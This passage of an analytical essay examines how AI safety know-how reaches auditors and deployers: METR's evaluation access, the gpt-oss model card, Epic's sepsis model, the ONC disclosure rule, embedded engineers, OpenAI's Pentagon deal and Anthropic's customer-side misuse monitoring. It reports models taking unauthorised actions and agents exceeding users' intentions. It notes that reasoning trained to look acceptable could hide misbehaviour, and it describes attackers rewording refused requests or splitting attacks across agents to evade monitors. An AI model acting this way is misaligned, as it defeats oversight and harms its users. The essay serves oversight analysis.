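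Krell sells security services and offers no measurements, but the transcripts at OpenAI support his point about volume. The demand for auditors could also grow quickly. Six companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. If each company hosted six resident evaluators, they would need 36 people who understand advanced AI and don't work for a developer, though the agreement may not require this.

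Even an experienced auditor can't help with a model it doesn't receive in time. Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). AISI had tested the previous version, Mythos 5, and some weeks earlier had reported that it took unauthorised actions. Neither side has publicly explained the change or said that the relationship is over.

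Ticong points out that a later review can still find problems, but AISI missed the chance to have Anthropic fix them before launch. AISI may also lose some of its know-how when it misses a release. Its testers had learned how Anthropic's safeguards worked by attacking successive versions, and that knowledge goes out of date as the safeguards change.

### Depending on an invitation

All of this access was voluntary. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, but it accepts free computing and depends on them for access. A company that dislikes its findings can choose not to invite it back. Critics of the OpenAI investigation argued that no other industry would call such an arrangement independent. One critic wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and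 suggested legislation if companies wouldn't agree to it.

METR admits that the dependence affects its work. In the Frontier Risk Report, it says it offered the silent exit and contested relatively few redactions partly because it needed good relationships. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Wijk and colleagues add that treating a company harshly when it shares openly could teach others to keep incidents to themselves, and they say this influenced their decisions about drafting and redactions. In both cases, METR stands by its conclusions.

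Leaving out weak, minor criticisms is ordinary care if an evaluator also leaves out weak, minor praise, but METR doesn't say whether it did. METR's record on large conclusions is better than its critics suggest. In the same month that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, METR published its view that the company had understated the acceleration and might have crossed a safety threshold. An evaluator that was afraid to offend would probably have waited or used softer words.

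Dependence is more likely to affect which questions an evaluator gets to ask. METR can honestly stand by all seven of its answers about the OpenAI incident, but readers learn nothing from that about questions outside the agreement. Publication terms also vary widely.

| METR's work in 2026 | What the company could do before publication |
|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, four companies | Withhold its non-public information or leave silently, but not veto the report |
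| Document-only review, Anthropic | Veto the review or redact any part |
| Incident investigation, OpenAI | Redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Acceleration assessment, Anthropic | Redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so |
| Employee-level access, Anthropic | Redact only limited categories, such as customer data and some details of model design |

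The terms in the last row are the most favourable to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, and UA.News adds that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't send its inspectors away, whereas Anthropic chose METR and gave it access voluntarily. So far METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Others, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

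Working side by side can also make an auditor more dependent on the developer. As METR's six staff learn Anthropic's tools, habits and past mistakes, they gain know-how that is useful mainly at Anthropic, and they couldn't use it there if the company shut them out. A legal right of access would protect them from being shut out, but it would not guarantee much help, because a developer's staff can obey such a law and still volunteer nothing, like some of the laser physicists. Anthropic is encouraging its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues, and a law can't easily require that.

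## Deployers working from written guidance

Most deployers have no colleagues at the developer to ask. They have the least contact when they use open-weight models, which people can often download anonymously. In August 2025 OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It called the accompanying document a model card rather than a system card, because other organisations would build the systems around the models and make their own safety decisions.

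### What comes with the weights

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the protections OpenAI added during training. The company removed harmful material from the training data, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. It then trained the models to refuse requests for things such as illicit advice, and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. It also trained them to prioritize a "system message" from whoever runs the model over instructions from a business that builds an app on it, and to prioritize both over anything the user types.

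Both models did about as well on refusals and known jailbreaks as o4-mini, which OpenAI runs on its own machines. They did worse at keeping to the order of priority, and OpenAI doesn't know why. It warns that a licensee may therefore be less able to prevent jailbreaks with a rule in the system message. If the invented pharmacy chain wrote there that the model must never suggest a dose for a baby, a persistent customer could probably talk gpt-oss out of the rule more easily than o4-mini. The warning is a few lines long, and a licensee needs no special skill to act on it.

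OpenAI adds that some licensees "will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protections around its own services. The table compares the two, using OpenAI's other statements about how it runs ChatGPT.

| Protection | Does a licensee get it with the weights? |
|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Yes, though someone can train the missing knowledge back in |
| Refusals and resistance to known jailbreaks | Yes, though further training can remove them |
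| Priority of system messages over users | Yes, but weaker than in o4-mini |
| Filters that check questions and answers | No |
| Software that flags worrying conversations, and staff who review them | No |
| Account bans and referrals to the police | No |
| Fixes made after release | Only if the licensee installs a new version |

A licensee can rebuild the missing protections for its own service, but some will be weaker than the originals. For example, if a pharmacy that uses the model bans a customer who keeps asking how to poison somebody, that person can download the same model and ask it at home.

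### The work left to the licensee

Some of the remaining work comes with good instructions. The gpt-oss models require each conversation to be in a particular format, which separates the model's reasoning from the answer users see. OpenAI considers correct use of this format critical to getting the best from the models, so it supplies a guide and working code. For example, before requesting the next answer, the licensee has to remove the model's reasoning about earlier answers from the conversation. A programmer can follow this rule without knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

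The card also contains facts that a deployer can use immediately. On about 4,000 short factual questions, without internet access, gpt-oss-120b answered 78 per cent wrongly and gpt-oss-20b 91 per cent. The pharmacy should therefore connect the model to a database of medicines instead of relying on its memory. In a test of general knowledge in 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b scored 85 per cent in French but only 62 per cent in Yoruba, so a deployer in Nigeria knows to run its own tests.

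OpenAI also tells licensees to filter or summarise the model's reasoning before showing it to users. The company avoided training the reasoning to look acceptable, because a model under that pressure might learn to hide its misbehaviour. The reasoning can therefore include false statements and language that breaks OpenAI's policies, but licensees can monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI explains this alongside the instruction, which helps licensees see that training the reasoning to be polite could make it less useful for monitoring. Licensees still have to work out which signs to look for in their own services.

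Other guidance needs more interpretation. According to the card, the models don't replace a medical professional and are not intended to diagnose or treat disease, although gpt-oss-120b nearly matched OpenAI's o3 on a test of realistic health conversations. The pharmacy would have to decide whether a customer's question about the safety of taking two tablets together is about treatment.

Several developers also publish classifiers, separate models that check whether a message is safe. Meta's Llama Guard comes with a list of hazards. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", that each deployer can treat as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard checks messages against a policy that the deployer writes. With these tools, the pharmacy doesn't have to train its own filter, and it can test different policies on old conversations. But someone on the staff still has to write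 an overdose policy that allows messages from the worried parents.

OpenAI points out that licensees can also train gpt-oss to resist the jailbreaks they come across. They would first have to notice the jailbreaks, and would need machine-learning skills to do the training.

### No recall for downloaded models

When OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, every user got the fix because the product runs on OpenAI's machines. A fix to gpt-oss would reach only licensees who heard about it and installed it. OpenAI can't recall the model the way a carmaker recalls a faulty car, because it has no register of who holds copies and the licence lets people pass them on. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that after release it can't add protections or revoke anyone's access.

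OpenAI also can't see most of the failures, because the conversations take place on other people's machines, where its software and reviewers can't check them. It learns of a problem only if a licensee or a news outlet reports it. The licence doesn't require licensees to say what safeguards they have added, so OpenAI can't count how many have added any.

The company tried to make up for this with the tests that METR reviewed before the release. Those tests addressed catastrophic misuse, so they would not have shown how the model behaves after a pharmacy trains it on product leaflets. The pharmacy may be the only organisation that ever finds that out.

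### Epic's first sepsis model

Developers of hospital software know who their customers are, but those customers still often work from documents. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, released a model that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. The model regularly scores each patient, and staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

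In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the hospitalisations. They reported an area under the curve of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had claimed. This figure is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model 1. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, and that Epic disputed the study.

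Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis, which Epic had identified from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis isn't wrong, but that billing codes alone are an imprecise guide to what matters to patients. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model was partly predicting what they already suspected.

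Epic could have put both facts in a document, but a hospital manager might still have read that the model uses "medication orders" and not seen why it mattered, another case of mismatched salience. Someone who had both treated sepsis and built prediction models would probably have asked which medications.

Other hospitals got very different results from the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that the model's area under the curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in outside studies. A hospital that relied on any one of these studies could have badly misjudged how well the model would work on its own patients.

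### The second version at four health systems

In 2022, Epic released a new version that replaced a fairly simple formula with a combination of many decision trees. It also addressed the earlier criticisms of its method and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past records. In Epic's tests at three sites, the area under the curve was between 0.83 and 0.86.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports those two figures and cites a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as their source, though both figures would fit in any product leaflet.

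The researchers followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had adjusted the new model before using it. To compare the sites, they worked out the threshold at which each would catch 60 per cent of its sepsis cases.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
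| Threshold that catches 60% of cases (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because the model had no reliable score in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site and on every measure. Two of the four sites did better than Epic's best result, Oregon fell within Epic's range, and Michigan did slightly worse than Epic's lowest result. Epic's figures were honest and accurate, and if anything modest, but three of the four sites would have misjudged their own performance by relying on them.

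Staff still have to deal with many false alarms. At Michigan, the threshold in the table would have flagged about 6,100 patients in four months, of whom about 800 had sepsis. The model recalculates its scores every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. If every alert is counted, staff at the four systems would have had to check or silence between 21 and 35 alerts for every sepsis case that developed within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. Wong and colleagues suggest having a nurse check flagged patients, or discussing them in a team meeting.

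The study probably overstates the model's performance a little. Staff were already receiving its alerts, which may have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. The study can't show how the model performs at a hospital that hasn't adjusted it, or whether the model saves lives.

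### What only the hospital could find out

Epic couldn't have printed the right threshold in a manual, because no single threshold suited every site. Michigan would have missed more than 40 per cent of its cases if it had used Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would have had more false alarms if they had used Michigan's threshold of 14.

The last row of the table shows how the effect of a written warning depends on local facts. Epic tells hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count isn't back yet. A hospital has to check its own records to learn how often this happens. At Michigan, 30 per cent of sepsis cases met the definition within the first hour and without a blood count, so the researchers had to exclude them. A threshold that catches 60 per cent of the rest therefore catches only about 42 per cent of all cases (0.6 × 0.7). A warning would have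 come too late to help some of the excluded patients anyway, but a hospital with a faster laboratory would have to exclude fewer.

How common sepsis is also affects how far staff can trust an alert. Let *p* be the share of patients who develop sepsis, *s* the share of those patients whom the model flags, and *f* the share of other patients whom it flags by mistake. The share of flagged patients who really develop sepsis is then

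*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose the model flags 60 per cent of sepsis patients and 4 per cent of the others. If 1.8 per cent of patients develop sepsis, as at MetroHealth, about 22 per cent of the flagged patients have it. If 6.4 per cent do, as in Oregon, the figure is 51 per cent. The model is equally good at distinguishing sepsis patients from the others in both cases, but nurses at MetroHealth would soon learn to expect a false alarm.

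If Epic published this formula, each hospital could put in its own sepsis rate, but it would also need its own value of *f*, which at the thresholds in the table ranged from 4 per cent at MetroHealth to 17 per cent at Michigan. The researchers think the model does better with patients who arrive with sepsis than with those who develop it in hospital, which is harder to predict. Large specialist centres such as Michigan also have more complicated patients. Even if Epic explained these differences, a hospital would still have to test the model to learn its own *f*.

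Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce tools like Epic's without testing them first. In August 2025, three years after the new version of Epic's tool came out, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version and 95 were using the new one. The paper doesn't explain why, though Epic knows who these customers are and could ask them.

### The American rule on source attributes

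In late 2023 the US government tried to make such documents more informative. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health-record software, required vendors to disclose 31 "source attributes" of each predictive tool supplied with their software. The attributes cover the tool's purpose, output, uses to avoid, underlying data, fairness checks, external testing, performance, maintenance and update schedule, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). Vendors also had to manage each tool's risks. The rule covered tools that the Food and Drug Administration doesn't regulate as medical devices.

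Vendors had to comply by the end of 2024. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that users had to be able to see a plain-language description on screen or through a link.

In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop the requirement. It wrote in the Federal Register that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at a source attribute. It also knew of no sign that the disclosures had led anyone to remove a bad algorithm or test one on local patients. When it made the rule, ONC had estimated that hospitals would choose better sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years.

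ONC's other main argument was that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information during care. That is plausible, but ONC heard it from the software developers, who bear the cost of the rule. The lack of public evidence is also weak support, because hospitals had had access to the disclosures for only about a year. Vendors and hospitals may have records of who opened the disclosures, but they had little reason to publish those records.

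The founder of a company called Precoh replies in The Regulatory Review that the attributes were always meant mainly for the people who buy software and the committees that check its quality, rather than for clinicians, because buyers and committees need the same facts about every product to compare them. This is a better account of who could use a list of 31 items, though the on-screen descriptions show that the rule was also meant for clinicians.

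The California Department of Justice (2026) based its objection on an inquiry into hospital algorithms that it began in 2022. Many hospitals had told the department that important details were proprietary and that they relied on vendors' assurances that a tool was unbiased. The department also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry body, in which about 90 per cent of more than 150 respondents called transparency important. The inquiry is good evidence that hospitals lacked information, while the survey shows only that respondents wanted it. Neither shows that hospitals with the disclosures chose or used their tools better.

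ONC went ahead with removing the source-attribute and risk-management requirements. The final rule, published on 28 October, ends them on 28 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). They still apply in early December, but only for another three weeks. The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports earlier objections from hospitals and clinicians that the work of vetting AI would fall on them. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

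Hospitals can still ask for the same facts when they negotiate a contract, and large ones may get them. Under the break-even rule, this is inefficient, because a vendor could write the information down once for hundreds of customers. ONC in effect argues that the document saves its readers nothing, which would make it not worth writing however many readers it had. Vendors will also save money, but hospitals are unlikely to share in the savings. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) notes that ONC's analysis assumes developers will invest their savings rather than cut prices.

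### Missing information and missing skill

A document can be worth publishing even if very few of its recipients understand it, because those few can warn the others. ONC treated the lack of skilled readers as a reason to stop supplying the information, but some hospitals do have staff who could use it. The Michigan researchers could measure the first sepsis model's accuracy, which most hospitals would struggle to do, but only after it was already in wide use. If Epic had disclosed from the start that the model used antibiotics as a predictor and billing codes to define sepsis, people like them could have raised the problem earlier. Their published warning would then have helped hospitals where nobody could understand the disclosure.

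Other hospitals lack the skill or staff time to check their tools, however much the vendor tells them. Some in the California inquiry had removed race from their data to make a tool fairer, but didn't report checking whether this had reduced the bias. A tool can remain biased without using race directly. The California letter describes one that used the cost of a patient's past care as a measure of need, and underestimated the needs of Black patients because they had received less care. A hospital can check for this with its own records, so the vendor's secrecy doesn't explain why none reported doing so.

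The same distinction applies to licensees of open-weight models. A licensee who doesn't know that gpt-oss is weak at sticking to system messages needs only a paragraph from OpenAI explaining this. If they still don't know how to test a chatbot against persistent customers after reading it, they need training, a tool or another person's help.

Part of the skill can go into software. Wong and colleagues analysed each health system's records separately and pooled only the results, so no patient data had to leave a site. A vendor could package a similar analysis as a program that any hospital could run on past patients' records before switching on the alerts. It would show how many cases each threshold catches and how many false alarms it causes. The hospital would need someone to check that the program had identified sepsis correctly in its records, and managers would have to decide how many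 false alarms a nurse can handle on a night shift.

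## Deployers with the developer's engineers or monitoring tools in house

Large customers can often get more than documents from AI developers. In 2026, AI companies expanded programmes that place engineers inside other businesses, OpenAI promised staff for the US military's classified systems, and Anthropic began letting companies keep the records for its misuse monitoring in their own storage. Most public information about these arrangements comes from the companies that sell them.

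### Engineers who build inside the customer's business

A forward-deployed engineer works inside a customer's organisation and builds AI systems using the customer's data and software. Palantir, a data-analysis company, created the role in the 2010s for government agencies with ambiguous requirements and very sensitive data, according to TechTarget's *The rise of the AI forward-deployed engineer*. Unlike a consultant, who typically studies a problem and recommends a solution, the engineer builds the solution and trains the customer's staff to run it.

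In May 2026 OpenAI launched a separate deployment company with more than $4 billion from 19 investment firms and consulting partners. It also bought Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. Goldstuck's *Embedded AI engineers are here* reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is investing $1 billion and plans to place thousands of specialists with customers. Anthropic plans to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of specialized engineers deployed by AWS, Anthropic*. American job adverts for such engineers rose from about 1,200 in 2025 to 7,300 in the first nine months of 2026, according to a count cited in the same article.

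Even so, most deployers will never have such an engineer. If Tomoro's 150 people worked in teams of three and spent three months with each customer, they could serve 200 customers a year. Working the same way, Anthropic's 10,000 could serve about 13,000. By the break-even rule, a visit makes sense for a bank with a large contract but rarely for a chain of pharmacies.

Anthropic's engineers are working with FIS, which supplies technology to financial institutions, on an AI agent for money-laundering investigations. Many of FIS's clients can then use the agent, which spreads the cost of the engineers' work. But these clients don't meet the engineers, so they depend on FIS to pass on whatever its staff learned.

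### Observe, build alongside, operate

AWS describes a handover in which the customer's engineers first observe the AWS specialists, then build alongside them, and finally operate the system themselves. This is close to the apprenticeship that Polanyi thought necessary for teaching skills nobody can specify.

The customer also keeps the system's design documents, its operating instructions and a "knowledge graph", which stores facts about the business and the links between them in a form that software can search. AWS says these protect the customer from losing knowledge when the specialists leave.

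Know-how also passes from the customer to the engineer. Ethan Barnes of Eranova, a company that automates office work with AI agents, told TechTarget that engineers working inside a customer's company uncover "undocumented processes, manual workarounds and edge cases". Barnes works closely with such engineers and has a commercial interest in them, but his claim fits what von Hippel and Tyre found when machine designers had to visit the factory.

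It is less clear what customers learn about safety. Goldstuck writes that the engineers need to understand which decisions still require human approval, and that AWS promises encryption and hardware-based isolation. Encryption and isolation protect the customer's data, but they don't teach staff to tell whether a model refused to answer or lacked the information, or to notice when an agent has gone beyond its instructions.

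AWS mostly publicises results about speed. It claims that its approach can cut a deployment from months to days, and that a system for the taxi company Lyft resolved drivers' problems 87 per cent faster, though quick answers can still be wrong. None of the three companies appears to have published a safety result from its programme, such as how many harmful errors a customer's staff caught in the six months after the engineers left.

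The engineer may not work for the model's developer either. Of the four companies that advertised the most jobs, three were the consultancies Deloitte, Accenture and KPMG, and the fourth was AWS, which sells other developers' models alongside its own. An engineer from one of these firms may be very good at connecting an agent to a customer's records. But unless the developer has told the firm more, the engineer knows how the model fails only from its system card.

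### Avoiding lasting dependence

AWS earns money as long as the customer's system runs on its machines. Like the royalties in Hegde's biomedical licences, this income gives the seller a reason to make the technology work, but it gives AWS no reason to help the customer leave. Goldstuck points out that AWS builds these systems in the customer's AWS environment, so customers have to judge how useful their new skills and software would be elsewhere.

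A customer could test the handover before the engineers leave by having its own staff run the system for a month, including a rehearsed incident and a change of model. The engineers would watch and step in only when they had to, and each time they did, the customer would see what its staff still needed to learn. The customer should also train more people than it needs, since the plant at Bhopal lost many of the people trained at the start. If it keeps its own set of test cases, it can check a competitor's model without asking AWS.

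If the sequence works as AWS describes it, the customer learns to run one system. When the engineers leave, they take with them their experience of how similar systems fail at many companies, which the customer can't get from a single project. Know-how about the model's own safeguards mostly stays with its developer.

### Help that crosses a border

Export rules can restrict technical assistance to a licensee abroad even when the documents can be exported freely. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, covers technical assistance with items on its control list, including advice, training and help given by telephone. A supplier may need a permit if the help could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or to military use in a country under an arms embargo. The permit rule exempts information in the public domain, so a supplier could publish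 a manual for a listed item and still need permission to explain it by telephone. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not accessing them through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, though the exemption may not cover unpublished advice about a published model. Chinese regulations already treat technical services as a way of exporting technology, so the controls could apply to an engineer who helps install a restricted model abroad.

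### Cleared staff at the Department of War

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified work at the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. Talks between the department and Anthropic had collapsed hours earlier. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": the models may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

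OpenAI keeps control of the safeguards. The models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates and updates the classifiers that check how people use them. The company doesn't supply a version without safety training. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work with the government, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop".

OpenAI says it made the deal because it believes the military needs strong AI, as potential adversaries are adopting it, and because it wanted to calm the dispute between the department and the AI companies. It had previously stayed out of classified work because it didn't think its safeguards were ready. It argues that running the safeguards itself lets it check independently that nobody crosses the red lines. *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) reports that Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships,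 also said technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses.

Unlike customers in AWS's programme, who eventually take over, the department never takes over OpenAI's safeguards. Its staff may become skilled users of the models without learning to run the safeguards, and if OpenAI ended the contract, the department would be left without that know-how. This arrangement is deliberate, because a customer that could adjust the filters could also switch them off.

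In debates about autonomous weapons, "in the loop" usually means that a person must approve each action. OpenAI's explanation is looser, since it expects the researchers to "help improve systems over time". In its statement, the company doesn't specify how many people will do this, which records they can read or whether they can stop a particular use. A researcher who studies a sample of conversations every month can improve the filters but can't prevent misuse that has already happened.

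Critics have focused on the contract's wording, which allows "all lawful purposes". Its ban on directing autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the ban is narrower than OpenAI's red line. Departments can change their policies, and agencies have interpreted surveillance law broadly before. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, said every bad intelligence scandal of the past 30 years had a legal memo behind it. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes wouldn't loosen its limits.

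The cloud restriction may also prevent less than OpenAI suggests. An unnamed source told The Verge that mass surveillance needs so much data that it would run in the cloud anyway. Cloud software can identify and track a target before a separate device fires the weapon.

A classifier would have trouble applying these terms even if everyone agreed on them. Two analysts might type the same question about someone's phone records when only one has a court order, and the text alone would not show which one. Whoever reviews the case needs to know surveillance law and the facts of the investigation. An OpenAI researcher may know neither, while a government lawyer may not know how the model behaves. OpenAI's statement doesn't explain how they would settle such a case together.

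On 2 March OpenAI published additional contract language that rules out intentional surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from companies. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and hardware work, resigned five days later and said that surveillance and autonomous weapons had deserved more deliberation.

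When Glover wrote in March, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had released its full contract with the department, so the only support for OpenAI's claim to have more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement is its own statement. No public record since then appears to show how often the filters have blocked a request or how often a cleared researcher has objected, and such figures will probably stay secret. The researchers may come back with better instincts about what to test for, but they can't share the examples with colleagues who lack clearances.

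### Monitoring in the customer's own storage

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. An attacker may reword a forbidden request hundreds of times until one version works, or divide a break-in among several AI agents so that each task looks harmless. A developer has to store conversations for a while to catch this. Many businesses had "zero data retention" contracts, which required the developer to discard each conversation once the model had answered.

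In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company would keep conversations for 30 days, and a small group of approved reviewers could read those that its software flagged. Banks, law firms and other regulated businesses objected, because strict rules govern who may see their clients' information.

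Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September, offers them another arrangement. It works as follows:

1. The customer's requests and Claude's answers go into the customer's own cloud account, under encryption keys that the customer controls. They stay there for 30 days, and Anthropic keeps no copy.
2. Software scans these records for patterns across sessions and accounts. It looks for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone is using stolen passwords or access keys. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) adds that it can also catch agents exceeding their users' intentions, for example by breaking into an internal database.
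3. If the software finds something, it creates an alert that Anthropic calls a "Safety Case", which has nothing to do with the written arguments of that name. The alert gives the type of harm and the reference numbers of the conversations, but none of their text. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that the customer and Anthropic both receive an alert, but that Anthropic can't open the conversations.
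4. The customer's security staff review the flagged conversations and report back to Anthropic. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, gives them seven calendar days to respond on Anthropic's own platform.

On Amazon's Bedrock service and one of the Google versions, the cloud company operates the monitoring instead of Anthropic.

Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic's announcements, documentation and interviews. Several customers praise the design in the September announcement, but they helped to shape it and Anthropic chose the quotations. In the same month, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* noted that Anthropic had published neither an independent audit nor its specific criteria for treating something as unsafe. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the criteria from attackers, but a reviewer who receives only a category and some reference numbers has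 to work out what the software detected.

Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), citing the documentation, reports that safety records are stored in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. Reviewers therefore need either a tool that opens the records or a separate copy of the conversation. A company that keeps no other logs should find out which of these it will have before its first alert.

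### Who learns to judge a flag

Under the June policy, Anthropic's reviewers decided whether a flag was real. The customer's staff now decide, and in some ways they are better placed to do so. If an employee asks Claude to attack the company's own network, a colleague can find out in minutes whether this was an authorised security test, while a reviewer at Anthropic might never know.

The customer's staff will see far fewer cases than a central team would, though. If 100 customers each received five flags a month, and one flag in 50 was real misuse, a central team would see 500 flags and ten real cases every month. A reviewer at one customer would see a real case about once every ten months, and might reasonably come to expect false alarms. If an attacker used keys stolen from several customers, each customer would see only its own part of the attack. Anthropic could notice similar alerts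 arriving together, but it couldn't compare the conversations.

Anthropic writes that customers' teams are "already trained and cleared for that work", meaning the handling of protected information such as privileged legal papers and drug-safety reports. A bank's security staff probably also know a lot about stolen passwords, but they are much less likely to recognise the early steps of a biological weapons project, even in a conversation they have permission to read.

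Anthropic's announcement mentions no course, no practice cases and no way to consult one of its experienced reviewers. Even OpenAI's specialists had to go through cases together to settle when to call the police. Anthropic could write realistic practice cases without using any customer's data, and customers' reviewers could train on them much as the participants in the traffic-light experiment did. It could also let a customer's reviewer describe a hard case to one of its own by telephone, without sharing the text.

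Anthropic loses some know-how under this arrangement. It learns from customers' reports how many of its alerts were false, but it can't read the conversations to see why. It also can't check the reports against the conversations, and they may be unreliable because a reviewer might have to accuse a colleague or admit that the company's own agent misbehaved.

OpenAI's rival system, Private Safety Processing, sends the signal to OpenAI instead. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes this as a narrowly defined safety signal that doesn't expose the conversation. OpenAI's staff have seen more misuse than any one customer, but here they have to judge it from that signal alone. OpenAI planned to start the rollout in September, and it now tells customers in its developer documentation to set up their own storage if they want zero retention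 under the system.

### How far the rollout has got

Anthropic opened its system to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November, after private testing by Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe. The beta covers Anthropic's own platform and the Amazon and Google clouds, with support for Microsoft's still to come. This falls short of the broad availability Anthropic was aiming for this autumn. The company has not published how many customers have joined, how many alerts they have received or how many of those alerts were real.

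In the meantime, some customers have less monitoring than either arrangement provides. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lets eligible organisations use the Fable models with zero retention until they can switch, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets 31 December 2026 as the end of that period. The filters that check requests as they arrive still work for these customers. But without stored conversations, nobody can look for the slower attacks that led Anthropic to require retention in June. Anthropic can withdraw the exception if it detects that someone has misused it.

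Customers who have joined the beta still need to read the documentation closely, because the beta doesn't cover uploaded files, sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts, or workspaces set up for American health-privacy rules. Anthropic's *API and data retention* warns customers not to rely on the software to block features the beta doesn't cover. If an employee uploads a client's file through one of these features, Anthropic may store it under its ordinary rules, which the customer joined the beta to avoid.
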